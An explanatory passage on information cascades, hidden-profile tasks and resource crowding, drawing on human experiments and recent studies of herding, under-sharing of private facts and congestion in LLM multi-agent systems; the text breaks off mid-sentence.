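The strength of the signals determines whether a wrong herd can last. A lead of two signals that are each right 70% of the time gives odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of the leading option. A person with a contrary signal that is right 85% of the time has odds of about 5.7 to 1 for the other option, so she would break away and give the people behind her new information. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that a group can stay wrong for good if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. If there is no limit, somebody eventually arrives with evidence strong enough to overturn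 any mistaken herd, though that could take a very long time if strong signals are rare.

A cascade is a mixed case under the two tests for sorting failures, because full information would end it and a shared goal would also help. Take the third person, who has seen two choices of A and has a signal for B. If she chooses B, her chance of being right drops from 70% to 30%, but everyone behind her learns her signal. In a group of 101 that cared about all its members, the first 21 could follow their own signals and the rest could follow the majority of those 21. That majority would be wrong only 2.6% of the time, and on average about 93 people would choose correctly, compared with 85 in the cascade. Banerjee similarly notes that people who do not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

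### Why cascades break easily

Unlike a convention such as driving on the left, a cascade does not get harder to change as more people join it, because people who copy add no evidence to the two signals that started it. Suppose a cascade on A has run for years and somebody publishes one new signal for B, no better than anyone's private signal. A's lead falls from two signals to one. The next person with a private signal for B then has balanced evidence and follows that signal, so choices start to reveal people's private signals again.

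When signals are correct 70% of the time, one such publication corrects a wrong cascade about 41% of the time. It occasionally overturns a correct one, but still cuts the group's error rate from 15.5% to about 10.3%. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of repeated releases over 1,000 people, using signals that were correct 75% of the time and coin tosses to break ties. The chance of a correct cascade rose from 81% with no releases to 86% with one on average and 98% with ten.

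Releasing information early can make the group choose wrongly more often. Suppose everyone reads a report that is right 71% of the time before the first person chooses. The report outweighs any one person's own signal, which is right 70% of the time, so everyone follows the report and the group is wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as without it. An expert who chooses first and is only slightly better informed than the rest has the same effect. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, are said to have voted from most junior to most senior, which avoids this problem.

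Even the suspicion that the right option has changed can break a cascade. In one of the 1992 paper's examples, there is a 10% chance that the right option is redrawn at random after 100 people have chosen, and so a 5% chance that it changes. Person 101 then relies on her own signal instead of following the others. The group's behaviour reverses a little over 9% of the time, almost twice as often as the right option changes.

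Real reversals are harder to interpret. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village of 84 growers who were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share of growers who adopted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided it tasted worse. This is consistent with a wrong cascade that new information ended, but also with people simply trying the corn and disliking it.

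### What a moving price changes

A restaurant charges the same for dinner however many people have already eaten there, but the price of a share rises when many people buy it. In 1998 the economists Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed that this price increase is enough to remove the simple cascade.

Suppose a share will be worth either 0 or 1, with equal odds, and each trader has a signal that is right 70% of the time. Dealers set the price to the share's expected value given all the trades so far and, for simplicity, take no margin.

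| Purchases so far | Price | Value to a trader with a bad signal | Value to a trader with a good signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Like the third diner, a trader with a bad signal after two purchases still thinks the share is more likely to be good than bad. But the price of 0.84 is more than she thinks the share is worth, so she sells, and the sale reveals her signal. Because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, a trader's private signal always decides whether she buys or sells.

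Herding returns when the dealers are unsure about more than the share's value. For example, they may not know whether anything has happened to change it, while the informed traders do. The dealers then treat some of the early purchases as routine and raise the price too slowly. If two purchases have raised it only to 0.65, a trader who values the share at 0.70 despite a bad signal will buy. Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort prices much, because dealers who suspect it give less weight to the trades. Prices were seriously wrong only when there was also uncertainty about how well informed the traders were. All of this assumes that everyone interprets the price correctly, which LLM agents in trading tasks may not do.

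### Do people behave this way?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model in an experiment with two urns. The experimenters chose one urn and didn't tell the subjects which. Subjects took turns seeing a private draw from it and publicly guessing which urn it was, after hearing the earlier guesses. They earned money for guessing correctly. When the early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough that copying was rational, cascades formed in most cases. The sequences were short, so the experiment is better evidence that cascades start than that they last.

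Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added versions that used majority rule or rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. They also observed substantial cascades. As in the conformity version, people may copy others because they are rewarded for agreeing, regardless of what the others know.

People can all choose the same thing without being in a cascade. Each may still be using a private signal that happens to agree with the others, and a strong enough contrary signal would change their choice. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) separated the two cases by asking subjects for their beliefs as well as their choices, and by using signals that varied continuously in strength.

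Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely see people's private signals. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients turn down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue did. A patient might well infer that the others knew something, but researchers have much more trouble establishing what the patient would have decided without knowing about those refusals.

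### The Music Lab experiment, with people and with language models

Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided that problem in 2006 by running the same market several times. In their Music Lab experiment, people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and choose which to download. In eight separate "worlds", visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In a ninth, independent world, visitors saw no counts. Every world began with zero downloads, so differences between the worlds could come only from chance and feedback.

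The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then in a list ordered by downloads. Showing the download counts made success more unequal and less predictable, especially with the ordered list. A song with an early lead could win even if its appeal was fairly weak among listeners who couldn't see the counts.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 168,480 LLM agents running on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs so that none could have been in any model's training data, and gave the agents titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent looked at the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to that song's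 count before the next agent began.

Each model had 17 worlds to itself:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, with no counts and titles in random order
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, with counts displayed but titles still in random order
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, with counts displayed and titles listed from most to least recommended

The main measure was how far the songs' shares of all recommendations moved from their shares in the independent world. For each song, the researchers multiplied its share under influence by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to its independent share, then added up the results. This total, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if no share changed. Under strong influence it averaged 1.19 across the models. For comparison, it would be 1.16 if 48 songs started out equally popular and 15 of them then split the whole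 audience equally.

Mean divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that reason before answering diverged much less than the others. GPT-5 was close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as GPT-5. Under weak influence, popularity varied more between parallel worlds for all 13 models than it did for people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

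The researchers also compared two possible predictors of a song's popularity, its share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents in its own world. These are some of the correlations:

| Population | Independent share, weak | First 30, weak | Independent share, strong | First 30, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
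| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

A high correlation with the first 30 agents does not by itself show herding, since early agents with stable preferences will predict later ones anyway. Stronger evidence comes from comparing how well the first 30 agents predict the ranking with how well the model's preferences without visible counts predict it. The gap is small for GPT-5. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, which had little to do with the songs the model preferred when it saw no counts.

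Human markets tended to recover. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, downloads matched the independent ranking better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. The LLM worlds showed no reliable trend, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The lack of a trend doesn't always mean a failure to recover, since a model population that stays near its independent ranking has little to correct. Hashemi and colleagues note that the LLM worlds might have recovered in a longer run.

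Models with higher scores on a general benchmark index herded less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The sample included only 13 models, which also differ in size and training, so these correlations do not show that greater ability causes models to herd less. None of the 13 is a current frontier model, and newer models may well do better on this task. Populations of models that herded less did not always correct themselves.

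The comparison with people is rough. People heard the music, downloaded songs and could sample as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics, recommended songs and always picked four. Letting the agents pick 12 reduced mean divergence from 1.19 to 0.75. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched human replication is needed before attributing the gap to the difference between people and models. Each agent population also ran on a single model, so the results may not apply to teams that mix models.

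On the other hand, people in the independent worlds strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, and most of the models did not. Some of the human herding with an ordered list may therefore have come from reluctance to scroll, in which case the fourfold gap understates how much more the models responded to popularity than people did.

### Sensible copying, or sensitivity to a number?

An agent that picks the most recommended song could be treating other agents' choices as evidence and weighing them against its own evidence, as the third diner does, or it could just be drawn to large numbers. The Music Lab design can show that displayed counts change what a population chooses and that small early differences grow, but it cannot show whether agents are weighing evidence or just following large numbers.

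To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know what a rational agent would have done. Anderson and Holt could calculate the best announcement because they knew every draw. In the song experiment, there was no correct song, nobody measured any agent's opinion before it saw the counts, and agents earned nothing for being right. Popularity came up in every log of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which confirms that the counts entered its reasoning but not that it weighed them well.

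Much of the copying could have been sensible. At the first stage, an agent has only titles and counts to go on, and a title such as "Velvet Web" reveals very little about a lyric. The counts come from agents who read the lyrics, so an agent looking for four promising songs would have reason to rely on them, although a high count partly reflects how many agents opened the song. The agent would have less reason to rely on the counts at the second stage, when it can read the full lyrics itself.

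The results also don't establish a cascade in the strict sense. In every population, the songs that did well without counts still tended to do better than other songs when counts were shown, so the agents as a group were still using their own judgement. Hashemi and colleagues use "cascade" more loosely, for a lasting departure that depends on early history. One way to separate the two explanations would be to show agents randomly generated counts and tell them the counts are random, since a rational agent would ignore them.

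Questions with correct answers come closer to testing rationality, and the evidence from them is mixed. Hashemi and colleagues summarise several recent studies in which a model sees other agents' answers before giving its own. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models conform more when they are less certain, as a rational agent would. Models also conform more when the others sound confident, which is sensible only if confident agents are more often right. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that peer agreement on a wrong answer hurt more than agreement on a right answer helped. Han and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a task involving misinformation and found that more densely connected groups agreed faster but were more likely to be confidently wrong.

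Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested ways to reduce conformity in 23 models. Most of these methods made a model better at resisting peers who were wrong but worse at learning from peers who were right. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on harder science questions and factual recall.

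## Why do groups fail to use information that one of their members holds?

People in a cascade see one another's choices but not the reasons for them. Even when people can talk, they often don't mention useful facts that only they know. Psychologists study why with a test called a hidden profile. The facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, but the group can find the right one by pooling the facts that only one member knows.

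Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a hiring panel of five LLM agents chooses between two candidates, the better of whom has more positive findings. In the hardest form of the task, every panelist reads the same briefing, which has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each panelist also has private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Every panelist therefore sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, although the panel as a whole has eight for the weaker and eleven for the stronger.

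If the panelists voted before discussion, they would all make the same wrong choice. This is an information failure by the two tests for sorting failures, because the panelists already share a goal and would vote correctly if they had full information.

In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of hidden profiles in human groups. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) recounts that the groups discussed substantially more shared than unique information and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the complete facts.

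### Why shared facts dominate a discussion

Groups overlook private information partly because a fact known to five people has five chances of coming up. Suppose each panelist has a 30% chance of mentioning each finding they know. Somebody will mention a given finding from the briefing 83% of the time, but a private finding only 30% of the time. On average, the panel brings up 4.0 findings for the weaker candidate and 3.8 for the stronger, even though nobody is hiding anything. If each panelist had a 50% chance of mentioning each finding, the averages would be 5.4 and 6.0, and the discussion would favour the stronger candidate.

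Human groups also treat facts unequally after members have shared them. Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie found in 1993 that information carries more weight in a group's judgement when more members knew it before the discussion. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt reported in 2003 that people evaluate the same information differently depending on which option they already prefer.

Language models show something like the first effect. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, gave models a list of facts labelled with the agents who held them. The models gave extra weight to facts with many holders, even though the researchers had given those facts to every agent, so a fact held by four agents was no better supported than a fact held by one. Removing the labels, or shuffling them at random, raised accuracy on ordinary hidden profiles by 13 to 24 percentage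 points.

### The evacuation task

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use a task in which four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know the following seven facts:

- A bridge over the river leads to West City.
- A tunnel leads to East Town.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill.
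- Hotels in West City are ready with supplies.
- East Town offers shelter and volunteers.
- The school at North Hill is usable but lacks privacy.
- A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each leader also has one fact that the others lack:

| Leader | Private fact | What it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge is still open |
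| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water | The river will rise, perhaps not as far as the bridge |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Nothing against East Town |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | There is a fire somewhere |

The first two facts mean that the bridge will flood, and the last two mean that the fire has closed the tunnel. That leaves only North Hill, reached by its driveway. But no leader can work this out alone. Even leader 2, who has reason to worry about the bridge, would probably choose East Town. Knowing three of the four facts is not enough either, because the bridge or the tunnel would still look usable.

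Leader 3 has little reason to mention the truck. That fact matters only when combined with a second fact, and leader 3 doesn't know that leader 4 has this second fact.

Li and colleagues tested people and GPT-4.1 on three tasks of this kind. The people worked in groups of four, chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
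|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts but worse when it had to get them from other agents.

### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among them. They did not use results from after discussion to choose tasks, so they did not select for tasks on which discussion fails. However, their filter ensured that first impressions mislead, which is not true of every real decision.

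Across 15 models, when the facts were divided among agents, they were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with divided facts, at 67.1%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was 75 percentage points less accurate in this setting than with full information, and discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's accuracy. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

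For GPT-4.1, the gain from discussion was 0.348 (34.8 percentage points) with three agents and only 0.006 with seven:

| Agents | Tasks | Gain from discussion | Chance that every private fact comes out, if each does 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.348 | 51% |
| 4 | 58 | 0.250 | 41% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.064 | 33% |
| 6 | 5 | 0.197 | 26% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.006 | 21% |

The decline is uneven, and the last three rows are based on five tasks each. The larger groups also had a harder job because each agent in a generated task holds one essential fact, so a group of seven has to share seven facts, compared with three for a group of three. As the last column shows, this alone would lower the success rate even if every agent in the larger group were just as likely to share its fact, but it would not explain a fall to almost nothing.

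### Where the discussion goes wrong

A group can fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts, or because it hears them and draws the wrong conclusion. To separate these, Li and colleagues compared several ways of running the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

| Discussion format | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.037 | 0.173 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 0.241 | 0.713 |
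| Exchange, then decide | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 0.926 | 0.982 |

Both models failed to share the facts. They could combine them, since they did very well once every fact had been shared. Summaries helped GPT-4.1 much less, because a summary can only contain what somebody has already said.

The gains in this table are probably larger than they would be on the full benchmark. Under ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 scored 0.321 across all the four-agent tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.550 across the whole benchmark, both far above their scores in this table. Either the 18 tasks were unusually hard or something about the runs differed. The high scores with forced disclosure still support the diagnosis, whichever baseline is right.

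Instructions worked less well than forced disclosure. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 0.233 to 0.367, and telling them to share everything raised it to 0.467. Single agents with all the facts achieved 0.733, so the second instruction closed about half the gap. The standard prompt tells agents to answer in one or two sentences, which may discourage them from listing facts that don't obviously matter. Longer discussion did not solve the problem either, as accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and dropped to 0.133 at 20.

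Dissent had mixed effects on the same three tasks. Making one of four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.233 to 0.492, but a second dissenter lowered it to 0.342. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 0 without dissenters to 0.361 with two. A single dissenter cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 0.889 to 0.306. With so few tasks, the exact figures don't mean much, but designers can't assume that adding a dissenter will help.

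In the exchange-then-decide protocol, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two facts relevant to the decision and giving one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. With this protocol, a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rose from 0.043 to 0.743. The protocol probably helps because agents share facts before they settle on an answer, though Li and colleagues did not test its parts separately.

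### Knowing what to pass on

Agents often can't send everything they know, and what they send may leave out the part that matters. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), which studies agents with different views of the same maze, describes exchanging only proposed actions as a natural way to reduce communication. As with the diners, the others then learn what an agent concluded but not what it saw.

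Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe a case in which agents' conclusions reveal nothing about the evidence behind them. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it saw. The agents must therefore share the connector types to find out whether they match, because sharing their estimates adds no information. In a fuller version, combining agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the underlying specifications gave it in all 60.

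Asking first can also help. In another task, one agent had an error code, the other had a manual, and messages had to be short. When the first agent sent the code, the second could reply with the right entry, and the pair succeeded in all 100 cases. When the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, the pair succeeded in 74. This advantage disappeared when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit into the message.

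Unlike the agent with the error code, agents in a hidden profile don't know what to ask for, so they have to ask open questions, such as whether anyone knows a reason to avoid the tunnel. Li and colleagues observed that the stronger models probed for missing facts, while weaker ones tended to agree on East Town before the facts had been shared.

An agent can receive the evidence and still fail to use it. An encoded copy of a 1,024-entry manual fit into a longer message, but the final agent found the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. When it had more room to reason, it was right in all 25. Chu and Shen used small open models and artificial tasks, so a stronger model might not have needed the extra room.

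### Routing evidence and checking it

A system's designer can set rules for who sees which evidence and what enters the shared record, instead of leaving agents to decide what to share. Han calls such rules institutions and compares them with using a more capable model.

In Han's main experiment, the answer is one of 12 letters, and each of 16 clue cards gives a constraint, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. Each worker agent receives some of the cards and copies them into a structured form. The system checks each copy against the worker's card and adds the valid ones to a shared table. A final agent then answers from the table.

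| Cards given out | Decisive clues in the table | Trials where the table identifies the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers with 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers with 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers with 4 cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last arrangement guaranteed that every card reached someone, because cards could repeat in the other two. The second still did well because the clues overlapped, but in the evacuation task a single missing fact is enough to leave a wrong option open.

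Han compared a system with complete routing, which ran on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with an unrouted system that ran on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Both drew on the same deck and made the same number of model calls. The routed system was right 58 percentage points more often, despite using the smaller model. The larger model could reason better about the cards it received, but it could not infer constraints that were missing from them. The comparison favours routing, however, because the designer knew exactly which cards existed and could divide them perfectly. Someone setting up a team to diagnose a new fault would rarely know exactly what information exists.

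A shared record can also mislead a group if several reports come from one source. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and four independent reports, each right 70% of the time, agree on one of them. The chance that this answer is right is then about 97%. If three of the reports only repeat the first, the chance is 70%. Han tested this with several reports that repeated the same incorrect cue. Voting, repeated sampling and debate failed to correct the error, because each repetition looked like further support. An 8B system that checked each claim against its underlying record scored 68 points higher than a 70B model without checks.

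A check's effectiveness also depends on what it examines. In a separate test, Han added one false but correctly formatted report to the record. Comparing reports with the original evidence raised accuracy by 50 points over checking only their format.

These structures are unnecessary when a model is strong enough to do the same work from the raw material. Han tested this in three other set-ups: keeping track of updated records, choosing which expert to rely on, and handling strategic reports. The structures added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for DeepSeek V3.2, which still benefited greatly. Each set-up had only ten trials, and the clue cards were not tested in this way. But the clue cards suggest that a stronger model, though it can organise a messy record, can't use a fact that nobody has put there.

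### Newer models and methods

HiddenBench used models from 2025, and its agents did not know that their information differed. In August and September 2026, Mansuri and colleagues ran nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and told the agents on HiddenBench that each held a private piece of information. In each of three rounds, an agent gave its recommendation and could disclose one private fact. Discussion then produced large gains on HiddenBench. The notice about private information, the discussion format and most of the models were new, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

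The newer models still shared evidence selectively, tending to disclose facts that supported their own current answer. This would harm the hiring panel, where every panelist starts out preferring the weaker candidate and has one private finding in that candidate's favour. If each discloses that finding first, the panel has eight public findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A panelist who adds her own two private findings for the stronger candidate still counts eight against three. GPT-4o mini, a much older model, disclosed the decisive evidence more often than the reasoning models did, but used it less well.

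Mansuri and colleagues also modelled how a correct minority can win over a group. When an agent's private answer differs from the visible majority, it states the majority's answer with probability *c*, and in that case adopts it privately with probability *a*. If it states its own view instead, open disagreement can lead agents to reconsider, and *γ* measures how strongly this moves them towards the right answer. A small correct minority then changes in each round by a factor of

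1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows if *c*, the probability that an agent hides its disagreement, is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 27% a round if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they hide it 70% of the time.

The further a model's *c* was above this threshold, the less discussion helped. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that their *c* stayed above their thresholds. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion on the hiring task in all six models tested. In the song markets, reasoning models had herded less than other models, so the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the task.

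Making agents publish their private answers raised the gain only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models in that test already gave the same answers in public as in private. The formula also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start, because it leaves out recoveries that occur when an agent discloses a decisive fact. So for newer models, getting agents to share evidence probably matters more than getting them to admit that they disagree.

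*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate controller to draw out that evidence. The controller tracks how far the agents disagree, whether the latest message added anything new, and whether they are settling on an answer too early. It then chooses which agent speaks next and whether that agent should challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply new evidence. Average HiddenBench accuracy over 15 models was 28.5% when agents took turns and 84.3% with a controller that followed fixed rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 100%. Calling on agents who had said little made the most difference.

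On a second set of tasks, about group travel, the same rules raised accuracy less, from 49.8% to 65.4%. HiddenBench may overstate the benefit of any method that seeks out unshared facts, because its unshared facts are nearly always the useful ones. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 91% of the tasks correctly from the unshared facts alone and 6% from the shared facts alone. In a real group, a member's unshared information may also be misleading.

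Imel and colleagues therefore built 480 tasks in which the helpful, misleading and irrelevant facts could each be shared or private. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 88% when it answered from a short record that prioritized facts held by the fewest agents. On the new tasks, it scored 64.0% with the same rule and 64.5% when the record was filled at random.

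## Why do agents who read the same report overload one resource and leave another idle?

Pooling facts helped the village leaders and the hiring panel because each group had to converge on one right answer. Sharing facts can do harm when the best option can't serve everyone who chooses it. Suppose a status report shows that a server has spare capacity. If every agent reads it and sends a job there, the server rejects most of the jobs while another server sits idle, even though each agent read the report correctly.

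### The El Farol bar

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described this kind of problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 turn up, and otherwise wish they had stayed at home. No forecast that everyone shares can be right, because if they all expect 40 people, they all go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does.

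The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang later turned this into the minority game, in which agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) recounts that simple agents can keep attendance near capacity if their strategies differ. If they reason alike, attendance swings between too high and too low.

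A little arithmetic shows how much likeness matters. Suppose each of *N* people goes with probability *p*, and any two people's choices have correlation *ρ*. The variance of attendance is then

*N p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With 100 people and *p* = 0.6, average attendance is 60 however correlated their choices are. The standard deviation is about 5 if people choose independently, 16 if the correlation is only 0.1, and 49 if everyone does the same thing. Someone who monitored only the average would see nothing wrong, as with the electric blankets.

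### More route information, longer journeys

Crowding can also waste capacity when drivers don't act in unison and each responds perfectly to the traffic. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows that telling some drivers about an extra road can make those same drivers worse off.

In one example, drivers can take a direct road or travel in two legs, with two choices for each leg. One group, with 3.25 units of traffic, knows the street, the bridge and the direct road. The other group, with 1 unit, knows the lane, the ring road and the direct road. The first group then learns about the lane.

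| Stretch | Cost with traffic *x* | Traffic before | Traffic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leg: lane | *x*/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| First leg: street | *x* + 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Second leg: bridge | 4*x*/3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Second leg: ring road | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct road | *x* | 2.5 | 2.75 |

At first, every driver's travel time is 2.5. The first driver to combine the lane with the bridge would have a travel time of only 1.5, so others follow and both stretches fill up. Because the lane is busier, the second group switches to the direct road, which gets busier too. Traffic settles when everyone's travel time is 2.75, including the drivers who received the new information. The ring road is now empty, although it is the only stretch that traffic never slows.

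Acemoglu and colleagues also prove which networks can never produce the paradox. These networks consist of one or more sections in a row, and within each section every route includes some stretch that no other route uses. Two parallel roads qualify, but few real road networks do. For any other network, the theorem shows only that some set of travel times would produce the paradox, not how often extra information slows real traffic.

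Each driver who moves to the lane ignores the delay this causes others. That delay is an externality, as in overfishing. A shared goal would prevent the resulting loss, because drivers who cared about everyone's journey could go back to their old routes.

### When both firms use the same ranking

Agents that share a model create a different problem, because they make the same choices even if they never communicate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that its competitor can also use. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

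For a simple constructed case, suppose there are three candidates and only one is any good. A firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 60% of the time, and second or third 20% of the time each. The shared ranking puts the good candidate first 68% of the time, and second or third 16% each. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, averaged over who goes first, is then:

| | Competitor uses its own ranking | Competitor uses the shared ranking |
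|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| **Firm uses the shared ranking** | 49.2% | 42.0% |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42% chance of hiring the good candidate, down from 44% if both had kept their own rankings. When the first firm to hire makes a mistake, a competitor with its own ranking can still spot the good candidate, while one using the shared ranking takes the next name on the same flawed list.

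Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that cases like this exist under fairly mild conditions on the errors in rankings. The loss may be modest, as it is here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The firms lose out by repeating each other's mistakes, but when capacity is limited, agents with the same model can lose out even if they are all correct.

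### Sixteen agents and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each of 16 LLM agents had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers, A and B. In each of four rounds, the agents simultaneously chose to use A, use B or wait, without communicating. If a server received too many jobs, a lottery decided which jobs it accepted, and the agents whose jobs were rejected had to try again.

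In one test, both servers worked throughout, with A able to process six jobs a round and B two. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 12 groups did exactly the same thing:

| Round | Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Capacity left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
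| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

After the first round, the ten rejected agents could see that A had been crowded and B empty, so they all moved to B. The last two jobs needed a fourth round, although the servers could have handled all 16 in two rounds. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried A again and the jobs finished sooner.

In the main experiment, A is down for the first two rounds and then recovers. The agents also receive a report of each server's capacity, but it is two rounds old, so until the deadline it still lists A as unavailable. The request counts can help here because they show when an agent has succeeded at A. In one version with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, agents missed 74% of deadlines without the counts and 20% with them.

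An agent still had to try A first. In one version, adding a 69-word explanation that A could recover cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7%, while a reminder of similar length about the existing rules cut them only to 52%. The report's format also mattered. In a test where the first two rounds were scripted, almost no agents tried A when the explanation came with a compact report, but 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents did when it came with a longer report that gave each server its own timestamp.

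### The last nine jobs

The researchers scripted the first three rounds to test how agents use another agent's discovery. One agent tried A and succeeded, which left nine jobs and one round. The remaining agents then saw a record of that success. All the Haiku agents chose A, including those that had only the rule reminder, even though no Haiku agent with that reminder had tried A unprompted in the earlier scripted test.

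If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

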